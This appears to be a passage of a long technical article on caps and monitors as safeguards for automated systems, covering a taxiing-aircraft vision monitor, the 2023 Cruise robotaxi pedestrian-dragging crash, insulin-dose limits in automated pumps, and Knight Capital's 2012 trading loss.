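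Stopping, the obvious command to add to the taxiing model, isn't safe in every state either. An aircraft 10 cm from the edge and pointing outwards will roll off before its brakes can stop it, and one that stops on an active runway may be in another aircraft's path. The designer has to exclude such states in advance, for example by keeping the system off active runways and braking well before the edge. Wan and colleagues list this kind of exclusion as one of three ways to deal with states the monitor can't tell apart, along with using an action that is safe in all of them and handing over to the fallback.

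A speed cap also slows the growth of C. Suppose the last reliable picture showed the aircraft within 2 m of the centreline and pointed within 10 degrees of its direction, and then fog hides everything. If the aircraft goes straight, it can travel about 35 m before it could reach the edge. At 5 m/s it needs 12.5 m to stop, so it must start braking after 4.4 seconds. At 2.5 m/s it can wait 12.6 seconds, which gives the camera nearly three times as long to recover.

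### Monitors that share the camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a monitor to TaxiNet that checks the activity of the network's neurons. It rejects an image if that activity matches a pattern associated with large errors in earlier tests. The system then takes another picture, and stops trying after ten rejections in a row.

The monitor rejected 18% of the images. Among the images it accepted, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for distance and from 70% to 76% for heading. It caught 1,143 of 3,333 wrong headings, about a third, and also rejected 840 correct ones. It was designed to catch errors above 1 m or 5 degrees, which is not quite the same as catching every wrong choice of band.

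Ten rejections in a row would have a probability of about three in 100 million if the rejections were independent, but they are hardly independent when all ten pictures show the same shadow. The monitor may reject all ten, or it may accept a picture that misleads the network each time.

A single shadow that misleads both the network and its monitor causes a common-cause failure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that shared representations and data "create common-mode failure", another name for the same thing. The conformal shield has this weakness too, because it calculates its set from the network's own probabilities. A second, separately trained network would remove some shared errors, but if it used the same camera, it would still miss markings that the picture did not show.

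Comparing several learned systems does not help if they all depend on the same bad data. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that gave each of five software agents a trust score based on how well their reports agreed. It caught an agent when only that agent reported something wrong. When an attacker fed the agents false measurements, each drew the correct conclusion from the data it received. No agent's trust score fell below 0.48 out of 1, even as the network left its safe range.

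Separate sensors add information that the shared fault has not corrupted. In Al-Eryani's example, the attacker could not reach three counters inside the base stations, and those three alone were enough to determine the state. With them, the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six measurements the attacker could reach, up from two.

For a taxiing aircraft, the separate sensor could be a satellite navigation receiver with a map of the airport, since neither depends on light or paint. It could be less accurate than the camera, because it would only have to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, not on the centreline. Suppose the controller normally stays within 1.5 m of the line, the edge is 8 m from the line, and the aircraft points at most 10 degrees outwards. At 5 m/s, the aircraft moves 2.2 m sideways while braking, which leaves a margin of 4.3 m. This margin has to cover the receiver's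 error in both directions. If the receiver underestimates the distance from the line, the aircraft must still stop before the edge, and if it overestimates the distance, the monitor must not stop an aircraft that is following the line. The error can therefore be at most half this margin, or about 2.2 m. At 2.5 m/s, the braking distance is shorter, so an error of up to 3 m is acceptable.

The receiver can also fail, for example because of jamming, reflections from buildings or an outdated map. The shadow or fog that misleads the camera is unlikely to cause these failures, so the monitor would usually still work when TaxiNet did not. A power failure could disable both sensors, but a monitor can detect missing data and apply the brakes.

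## The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco

A taxiing aircraft whose camera fails can often brake and wait for help. A driverless taxi that stops where it is may block a busy street, so designers often give it a second fallback, pulling over. The car needs some picture of its surroundings to choose between the two. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over based on a wrong picture of its surroundings and dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 m) along a San Francisco street.

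Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent had access to the car's recordings and Cruise's engineers, but large parts of the public version are blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. Exponent's measurements are probably more reliable than its judgements about what the car could have avoided.

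### The two impacts

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the street on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

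The table gives Exponent's timeline, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time (s) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) from where it will hit her. |
| −0.3 | The car classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
| −0.25 | At 19.1 mph, the car sends commands to brake and steer right. |
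| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels makes it stop again. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest. |

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Its deep-learning model predicted how people and vehicles would move, and the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way.

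After the first impact, the car recognised the pedestrian only intermittently. It braked too late, but the braking did not depend on recognising her. The car braked because it detected something in the road ahead, and it treated any unclassified object as a possible person.

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before contact, but she landed in its lane at that moment, so even a computer would have had no time to react. Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own numbers. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her. With the average deceleration it achieved after the impact, it could have stopped in about 7 m. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a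 car should treat a collision with a pedestrian in the next lane as a warning, because what happens next is unpredictable.

### Why the car pulled over

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that this is only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk isn't guaranteed to be as low as possible.

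Cruise's software chose a response according to what the car had hit and where. It treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a possible person, so its failure to recognise the woman made no difference at this stage, but it got her position wrong. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, it could move to the outermost lane and stop.

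To determine which side of the car had hit something, the software checked where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. The woman was lying so low that the car's body hid most of her from its lidars, the laser sensors that supplied these positions. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

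The second error was in the car's map, which had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car was already in that lane and had no need to move. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was.

The car also stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, without waiting for anyone to check. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

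Cruise had a more cautious scheme for equipment faults. A car with a moderate fault would pull over, while one that had lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. Stopping makes sense in the second case because it requires little more than brakes, whereas pulling over requires a clear path and a correct map. Exponent found that the car had no hardware or software fault in the crash, so it behaved as if it could still pull over safely. But a car that has just hit something it can't identify has also lost part of its ability to drive safely, even if every component works.

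### What stopped the car

Without a further safeguard, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). It stopped after 20 feet (6 m) because a check for malfunctions detected that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Koopman attributes the difference to the woman's legs. The check needed no information about people, so it worked even though the car had not detected that she was there.

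The check was slow, however. The car had been moving for four seconds before the check triggered, and it took another three to stop. Koopman points out that the "immediate stop" Exponent describes was gradual. The car reached 7.7 mph, but only briefly, since 20 feet in seven seconds is an average of 2 mph. Its traction control had reacted to the woman's resistance two seconds before the check triggered. If that signal had also stopped the car, the dragging would have been shorter.

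### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driverless systems. The update changed how the software detects collisions and chooses a response. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The choice of fallback is better informed, but it still depends on how the software perceives the collision.

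Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove a million miles a week would have one every ten weeks to two years. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate. The collision in San Francisco makes the higher rate more plausible, though one event can't settle the question.

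NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025) that reports five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. By then Cruise had stopped operating, and none of its software was driving on public roads.

### A rule to stay put after any contact

A simpler remedy would be to keep the car still after any contact until a person allows it to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that would have avoided the dragging entirely. The rule would have worked here because the car detected a collision and was wrong only about where it had happened.

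The rule still needs a reliable signal that the car has touched something. Suppose a 1,700 kg car hits a 70 kg person, who then moves along with it. The car loses about 4% of its speed, which is 0.7 mph at 18.6 mph but only 0.1 mph at 3 mph. At walking pace, the accelerometer reading could easily look like light braking or a bump in the road. A pressure-sensitive strip along the bumper would be better, although it would miss contact made only by a wheel, which the wheel sensors could help detect.

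The car also needs a signal that it may move again. Koopman wants the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the vehicle, to be known before the car moves. A remote operator could often judge this from the cameras. In the Cruise case, one camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. Someone lying entirely under the car might not appear on any camera, so the operator may have to send a person to look. If the connection fails, the car stays where it is.

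The main drawback is false alarms. A pothole, a thrown bottle or a kick to the bumper could strand a car. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. Koopman suspects this criticism encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly, but still considers a brief wait justified.

### When standing still is worse

Waiting even briefly on a railway crossing could kill everyone in the car. A freight train may need a mile to stop, so the car has to get off the tracks even if someone might be under it.

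Fast traffic is dangerous for a similar reason. Suppose a driver comes round a bend at night at 65 mph and sees the stopped car 100 m ahead. Exponent cites reaction times of 2 to 3 seconds for unexpected hazards at night. A driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes firmly at 6 m/s² needs 143 m to stop, and so hits the car at about 50 mph. Hazard lights help only if the driver can see them from more than 100 m away.

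A designer could make exceptions for such places using satellite positioning and a map. Neither depends on recognising the person, but both can be wrong, as the mislabelled lane edge was. If the map marked an ordinary street as a railway crossing, the car could drag somebody again. It would be safer to keep the exceptions few and to prevent the car from entering a crossing until there is room to leave it.

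The controller could also cap the car's driving force at a very low level. On a level road, a 1,700 kg car needs about 170 N to overcome rolling resistance, and dragging a 70 kg person takes roughly another 480 N. With a cap of 400 N, an unobstructed car could creep 15 m in about 15 seconds, but one with a person trapped underneath would probably stall. The person would still feel a push of up to about 230 N, more than the 140 N limit for a robot arm clamping someone's chest. The controller would also have to adjust the cap for slopes, because even a 3% gradient changes the required force by 500 N.

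### How injury risk rises with speed

All these rules apply after the car has hit someone. A speed cap reduces the harm of the impact itself, whether or not the car recognises the person.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated how much speed matters from 202 US crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they reweighted theirs to match national statistics. For a vehicle of average height and a pedestrian of average age, their formula for the probability of a serious or fatal injury is approximately

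p = 1/(1 + e^(0.46 − 0.091(v − 42.8))),

where v is the impact speed in km/h. Each additional 10 km/h (6 mph) multiplies the odds of such an injury by about 2.5. "Serious" means at least grade 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which grade 1 is minor.

The risk is 10% at 15 mph, a common benchmark for a safe impact speed. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the study by the road safety institute IIHS, gives risks of 18% at 20 mph, 32% at 25 mph, 50% at 30 mph and 67% at 35 mph. The risk of death rises from 1% at 20 mph to 19% at 35 mph.

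The vehicle's shape also matters less at low speed. At 35 mph, a typical pickup truck causes serious injury in 91% of cases and a typical car in 52%. At 15 mph, the risks are 11% and 9%.

The curve describes only impacts, not what happens under a vehicle. At 7.7 mph, the highest speed the robotaxi reached while pulling over, the formula gives a risk of only about 4%. Yet Koopman thinks the dragging undoubtedly made the woman's injuries much worse. A speed cap that makes impacts survivable can therefore leave dragging and crushing almost as dangerous as before.

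### Speed and mass caps for delivery robots

Some laws cap both speed and mass for small machines that share pavements with people. West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §17C-24* covers "mobile carriers", which transport goods while staying near their owner. They must weigh less than 100 pounds (45 kg) without cargo and have a maximum speed of 12.5 mph (5.6 m/s). Their kinetic energy is then at most

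½ × 45.4 × 5.59² ≈ 710 J.

Other limits are much looser. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 606*, passed in 2026, defines a delivery device as one that weighs less than 500 pounds (227 kg) without cargo and travels at no more than 20 mph. That allows about 9,100 J of kinetic energy, nearly 13 times as much.

The table uses the contact model for robot arms to estimate how much of this energy, at most, goes into deforming the body and the vehicle when a 70 kg person is free to move. It includes a 1,700 kg car for comparison.

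| Vehicle | Speed (mph) | Kinetic energy (kJ) | Energy into the collision (kJ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Virginia mobile carrier, 45 kg | 12.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Louisiana delivery device, 227 kg | 20 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Car | 15 | 38 | 1.5 |
| Car | 20 | 68 | 2.7 |
| Car | 25 | 106 | 4.2 |

The Louisiana device has less than a seventh of the car's mass, but at the same speed it puts about 80% as much energy into the collision. As with heavy humanoids, extra mass adds little when the person is free to move away, and IIHS also expects vehicle weight to play only a small role in pedestrian crashes. A mass cap helps much more if it is below a person's weight, as in West Virginia, or if the machine runs over someone.

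These calculations don't translate directly into injury risks, because a low robot hits the legs and may do most of its harm by knocking a person over. Both weight limits also exclude cargo. A 45 kg carrier with a 45 kg load has twice the energy of an empty one at the same speed, so a designer who wants to cap the energy also has to limit the load or reduce the speed when the machine is full.

### What a speed cap would cost a car

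A mass cap of 45 kg is impossible for a car that carries passengers, but a speed cap is possible on city streets. On 2 October, a cap of 15 mph might have prevented the Cruise car from touching the woman. When she landed, the car would have been about 10 m from the point of contact, almost 4 m further back than it was. With the same half-second delay before braking and the same average deceleration, it would have needed about 9 m to stop. The margin is small, and the calculation assumes that the car would have detected the obstacle just as quickly from further away, but the cap would not require the car to recognise people any better.

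Lower speeds would make journeys longer. Three miles take about 7 minutes at a steady 25 mph and 12 minutes at 15 mph. The percentage difference would be smaller in practice because both cars would wait at the same traffic lights. Slower robotaxis would also delay the drivers behind them, some of whom might overtake dangerously.

A 15 mph cap is unsafe on a 65 mph road, because traffic would approach the car from behind 50 mph faster than it was moving. A car that uses both city streets and motorways therefore needs a cap that changes with the road. It could set the cap from its position on a map, which would still protect a pedestrian the cameras had missed on a city street. The protection would be much weaker for someone walking along a motorway after a breakdown, where the cap would be high and the car may not be prepared for a pedestrian.

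## Automated insulin delivery: caps on doses when the glucose reading is wrong

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject or infuse it. Insulin doses, like a car's speed, are hard to cap at a single value because the right amount changes with the situation. A dose that is right when a person's glucose is high could kill them when it is normal.

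In an automated insulin delivery system, a small sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm turns recent readings into a dose, and a pump delivers it. Pumps give a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, mostly for meals. Most commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning the algorithm adjusts insulin by itself but the user still enters meals.

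### How the sensor goes wrong

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind the blood when glucose changes quickly. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* also lists drift, interference from drugs, and pressure as sources of error. Sleeping on the sensor reduces the blood flow around it, which lowers the reading without lowering blood glucose.

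A false low makes the algorithm withhold insulin. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a 2026 case report on a child, describes this happening repeatedly, often followed by high glucose. When the sleeper rolls over, the reading recovers, and an algorithm that extrapolates trends might mistake the recovery for a rapid rise and add insulin.

Falsely high readings are more dangerous than falsely low ones. According to *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, acetaminophen (paracetamol) raised the readings of several older sensors, and vitamin C can raise those of the FreeStyle Libre. The Dexcom G6 sensor blocks the effect of acetaminophen at recommended doses.

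Nobody can remove insulin from the body once a pump has delivered it, and even fast-acting insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, sometimes before anyone notices. Too little insulin usually causes harm more slowly. Glucose rises over hours, and without insulin the body starts to produce dangerous amounts of acid, a condition called ketoacidosis.

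An insulin pump has no state that stays safe indefinitely. Stopping delivery is the pump's best response to an overdose, but a pump that stays off all night can put its user in hospital.

### A false reading of 300

The following is arithmetic to show how caps work, not dosing advice. Suppose that a person's true glucose is 100 mg/dL, comfortably inside the usual target range of 70 to 180, but the sensor reads 300. The algorithm aims for 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. The algorithm calculates a dose of

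(300 − 110)/50 = 3.8 units.

The table shows where glucose would end up under different dose caps if the reading were wrong, and what the same caps would do if it were correct.

| Cap on the dose | Final glucose if the true value is 100 | Final glucose if the true value is 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −90 | 110 |
| 1 unit | 50 | 250 |
| 0.5 units | 75 | 275 |

A negative value is impossible, so the first result only means that the dose is far too large. With a cap of 1 unit, the person still ends up at 50, which is dangerously low. A cap of 0.5 units leaves them at 75, just inside the target range.

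But the algorithm runs again five minutes later. If the sensor still reads 300 and the algorithm gives another 0.5 units, the person's glucose is heading for 50, as with the larger cap. After the fourth dose, 15 minutes after the first, the calculated glucose level reaches zero. The cap limits each dose but not the total, so the pump could deliver 6 units in an hour without exceeding it. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had the same weakness.

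Most algorithms track insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has yet to act. The reference design of OpenAPS, an open-source project whose users build their own systems from existing pumps and sensors, predicts eventual glucose by subtracting the expected effect of this insulin from the current reading. In the example, such an algorithm would stop after eight doses, when the total reached 3.8 units. Tracking insulin on board keeps the algorithm from repeating the dose indefinitely, but the false reading still determines the total, and the cap on each dose only spreads the overdose over 35 minutes.

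A cap on the running total works better. If the software allows at most 0.5 units of extra insulin on board, it gives one dose and then waits, whatever the sensor reads. As the body uses up that insulin, however, the allowance refills, as some energy tanks for robot arms do. If the body uses up half of the active insulin every two hours, keeping 0.5 units on board takes about 0.17 units an hour, which lowers glucose by about 9 mg/dL an hour. The person would reach 70 mg/dL after about three and a half hours. That is much slower than without the cap, but a sensor that stayed wrong all night could still cause a severe low.

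A fixed allowance for the whole night would bound the total. It could also run out when the person really needed insulin.

### Limits in two systems that people use

OpenAPS contains no machine learning. Its designers did not let the original version, oref0, give boluses because they wanted it to stay safe even if a software bug sent the same command repeatedly. According to the design document, pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often one can be given, so software that repeated a bolus command could deliver a lethal amount. Oref0 instead sets only a temporary basal rate, usually for 30 minutes. Repeating that command extends the period slightly but does not make the insulin flow faster.

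Three ceilings apply to this rate, and the lowest one counts:

- the maximum rate set in the pump, which ignores any command above it;
- three times the highest basal rate in the person's daily schedule;
- four times the rate scheduled for the current time.

Suppose the person in the example has a scheduled rate of 1 unit an hour all day. To deliver 3.8 extra units in half an hour, the algorithm would need a rate of 8.6 units an hour, but the cap limits it to 3. That is still 2 units an hour above the scheduled rate, so a single 30-minute command adds 1 unit and sends the person's glucose towards 50.

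The rate cap alone slows a dangerous low here but doesn't prevent it. OpenAPS relies on the user to prevent it by eating fast-acting carbohydrate. If 10 grams offset one unit of insulin, 20 grams an hour would be enough. The design document claims that the user can "completely prevent any adverse outcome" this way, which seems too strong for a user who is asleep.

The limit on insulin on board is stricter. By default, oref0 may not raise the total above what the user's boluses account for. It can give extra insulin only to make up for insulin it withheld earlier. With this setting, the false reading of 300 would normally produce no extra insulin.

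A later version, oref1, does give small boluses after meals, each limited to a third of the calculated need. This limit protects against two controllers dosing at the same moment, because together they could deliver only two thirds of the need. It gives little protection against a false reading, because a third of 3.8 units is still about 1.3 units, enough to lower the glucose of the person in the example to 37, and the next calculation can add a third of what remains. Before each dose, oref1 also checks the pump's history and how much insulin is left in its reservoir. Those checks catch insulin the software has failed to count, but not a wrong glucose value.

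The commercial system Omnipod 5 uses a body-worn pump called a Pod. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in its 2025 clearance letter that the dosing algorithm is installed on the Pod itself (FDA, 2025). If the Pod receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode in which it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics. It does the same while a new sensor warms up.

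| Limit | Information it uses | Does it hold if the sensor reads 300 instead of 100? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum rate in the pump | The commanded rate | Yes |
| Multiples of the scheduled rate | The user's basal schedule | Yes |
| Maximum insulin on board | Past doses, and how long insulin is assumed to act | Yes |
| Return to the preset rate | Time since the last reading | No, because data are still arriving |
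| A third of the calculated need | The glucose reading | No |
| Suspending insulin when glucose is low | The glucose reading | No |

Limits that hold when the glucose reading is wrong still depend on correct settings. AndroidAPS, a related phone app, has hard-coded maximum basal rates of 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult, 12 for an insulin-resistant adult and 25 for a pregnant woman. If a parent chose "adult" for a small child, the maximum would be five times the child limit.

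The preset rate is also a guess about the person's condition, since it suits someone whose glucose is normal and steady. If their glucose was already falling when the data stopped, perhaps after exercise, even the preset rate may deliver too much insulin.

### Neural networks that copy an existing algorithm

A group at the University of Virginia has tested neural networks that calculate insulin doses. Its conventional algorithm uses model predictive control, which simulates how glucose would respond to different doses and chooses the best sequence. This takes a lot of computation for a chip in a pump. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group trained networks to reproduce the algorithm's output. Two of these networks received regulatory clearance for tests in people, the first for any neural network that doses insulin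 directly.

UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that the first trial, of the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), involved 15 adults. Each spent two sessions of about 20 hours in a hotel, one with the network in control and one with the original algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and six other randomised trials. The developers had trained the network on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original algorithm's operation. The network needed 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 for the original algorithm, and given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour.

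The network in the next version, part of a system called AIDANET, takes up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a trial in which six adults used it for a week in daily life and spent another week on their usual treatment. On most days they did not tell the system about meals.

The table gives the share of time that participants' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the share below 70.

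| System | Compared with | In range, network | In range, comparison | Below range, network | Below range, comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAP | The original algorithm | 86.1% | 87.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Miniature AIDANET | Usual treatment | 66.4% | 63.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

These results show that a network can closely copy a good dosing algorithm, but they are weak evidence about rare accidents because NAP controlled insulin for only about 300 hours in total. Even if no severe low occurred in that time, the 95% confidence upper limit on the rate would be about one per 100 hours, or a little under two a week.

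A close copy also reproduces the original's response to bad data. If the sensor reads 300 instead of 100, the network will recommend roughly the same overdose as the algorithm it learned from. Small copying errors could add up too. In a retrospective comparison reported by Rodrigues and colleagues, 99% of the miniature network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original's. An error of that size would change glucose by less than 2 mg/dL for the person in the example, but an hour of such errors in the same direction would change it by 19 mg/dL. The network matched the original exactly when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where an excess would be most dangerous.

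Rodrigues and colleagues report that the NAP researchers called for external safety supervision because nobody can easily inspect how a network arrives at a dose. In the early trials, people provided part of that supervision. *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a trial of the miniature network that began with about 36 hours in a hotel, followed by a week at home with remote monitoring. Remote monitoring can catch a network that behaves strangely, but it is less useful when the sensor is wrong, unless the staff have some reason to doubt the reading.

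A larger trial, with a target of 40 participants, began in September 2025. It compares AIDANET with and without meal announcements (PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study*).

### What stayed outside the learned part

Other trials divide the work between learning and safeguards differently. In the PEPPER system, software learned from a person's earlier meals to recommend insulin boluses, and separate safety limits could reduce them. Rodrigues and colleagues report that these limits constrained 5% of recommendations for the median participant, which suggests that a dose limit need not interfere much with ordinary use. Time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with a standard bolus calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

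The main controller in exMPC, an exercise-aware system, used model predictive control with activity data from a smartwatch. As a safeguard, a neural network predicted low glucose and suspended insulin. Over 76 hours, participants' glucose was in range 71.2% of the time and below range 0.96%. The comparison system had the same safeguard, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The safeguard also depended on the glucose sensor, so a falsely high reading could have made both it and the controller miss a coming low.

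In a trial in China, doctors served as the safety check on a learned system that recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They adopted 98.9% of the recommended doses, and glucose control was about as good as with doses chosen by senior specialists. The high adoption rate may mean that the recommendations were good, or that busy doctors approved nearly all of them whatever their quality.

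Systems that learn their own dosing strategy, instead of copying an existing one, are mostly still in simulation. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with eight methods designed to respect safety constraints. The policies often broke those constraints on simulated patients that were not in the training set, because people respond to insulin differently. The researchers added a shield that predicts glucose for each candidate action and makes risky ones less likely. With the shield, time in range rose by 13 to 14% for strong policies.

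The shield's predictions come from another learned model, which adapts to each patient but starts from the measured glucose, so the shield protects more against wrong assumptions about the patient than against wrong readings. If the sensor wrongly reads 300 mg/dL, the model will probably predict that a large dose is safe. The shield also has a fixed rule that blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate when measured glucose is below 60 mg/dL, but that rule also depends on a correct reading.

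*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a controller that provably keeps glucose within safe bounds for every patient in a chosen range, even with worst-case meals and estimation errors. The proof covers errors only up to the size the designer assumed. If that size were 200 mg/dL, the same estimate could come from a patient at 100 or a patient at 300.

### US rules for dosing controllers

In December 2019 the FDA created a category for "interoperable automated glycemic controllers", defined in section 862.1356 of its regulations. These programs calculate drug doses from glucose and other inputs and command a connected pump to deliver them. They are in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and must meet special controls. A manufacturer can usually get a new one cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a controller already on the market. The FDA uses the rule regularly,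 and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared a Medtronic program under it in February 2026.

According to T1D Exchange, the rules treat the sensor, the controller and the pump as separate devices that can work together. This separation suits learned controllers because a maximum rate enforced by the pump still applies when a manufacturer retrains or replaces the dosing algorithm, and engineers can test that limit without knowing anything about the algorithm.

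MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA authorised the first such controller, the agency acknowledged that incorrect calculations and commands "can still occur" and that lost communication or a cyberattack could lead to wrong doses.

The Medtronic program is called Predictive Low Glucose Technology. A function that only suspends insulin and later restores the preset rate can never deliver more than that rate, no matter how wrong the sensor is. It can, however, withhold insulin for too long.

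### What tight caps cost

One objection to tight caps is that they prolong high glucose in people who already spend too much time with it. In the example, a true reading of 300 calls for 3.8 units. A cap of 0.5 units leaves the person at 275, and oref0's default setting might give them no extra insulin. Years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves, so a cap that prevents a rare overdose may cause more harm than it prevents.

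*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised time in range by 11.74%. If that means percentage points, it is about 2.8 hours a day. A system that could only withhold insulin would lose much of this benefit. But none of the trials described here compared a tight cap with a loose one, so they don't show how much a cap reduces time in range.

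One response is to keep the automatic cap low and let the user exceed it. In oref0, the person gives their own boluses for meals. CamAPS HX, which is fully automated, has a "Boost" function that temporarily increases its dosing. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial in which researchers told participants not to use Boost routinely. Letting the user exceed the cap works well when they know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that they have just eaten a large meal, but badly when they press "Boost" because the same faulty sensor shows 300 mg/dL.

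A system could cap extra insulin at 0.5 units when it has only the sensor reading, and raise the cap for a limited time after a finger-prick test, which does not rely on the sensor, confirms that glucose is high. In the example, the test would show 100 and the cap would stay at 0.5 units. If the true value were 300, the person could have the full 3.8 units. The drawbacks are a sore finger and, at night, an alarm that wakes the person. Many users would probably turn off a system that asked for tests often, so the cap has to be loose enough to treat ordinary highs without one.

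## Trading programs and AI agents: caps on orders, spending and permissions

An insulin pump enforces its maximum rate by ignoring larger commands, whatever the dosing software has calculated. Designers can cap programs that act on accounts and data in a similar way, but they must first decide what to cap. For a robot arm, force is a good choice, because a hard push injures a hand even if the robot has mistaken it for a box. In a trading account, the closest equivalent is the money at risk. In a database, it might be the number of records a program can change. An equivalent is hard to name for a program that fills in web forms, since one false statement can do serious harm.

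### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in ordinary, hand-written software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the loss to a router. This program split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The fault built up over several years:

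1. The router once had a function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it when the child orders had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
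4. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which now had no working counter and kept sending child orders.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but the router never received this information, so it kept trading as if customers were still waiting for their shares. This was a misperception, even though no camera or learned model was involved. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

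From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Once the losses started, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### A limit that blocked nothing

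Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded that limit. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion, so an automatic block at $2 million might have kept the loss to around $140,000. The loss could well have been smaller, because Knight's own orders were moving prices.

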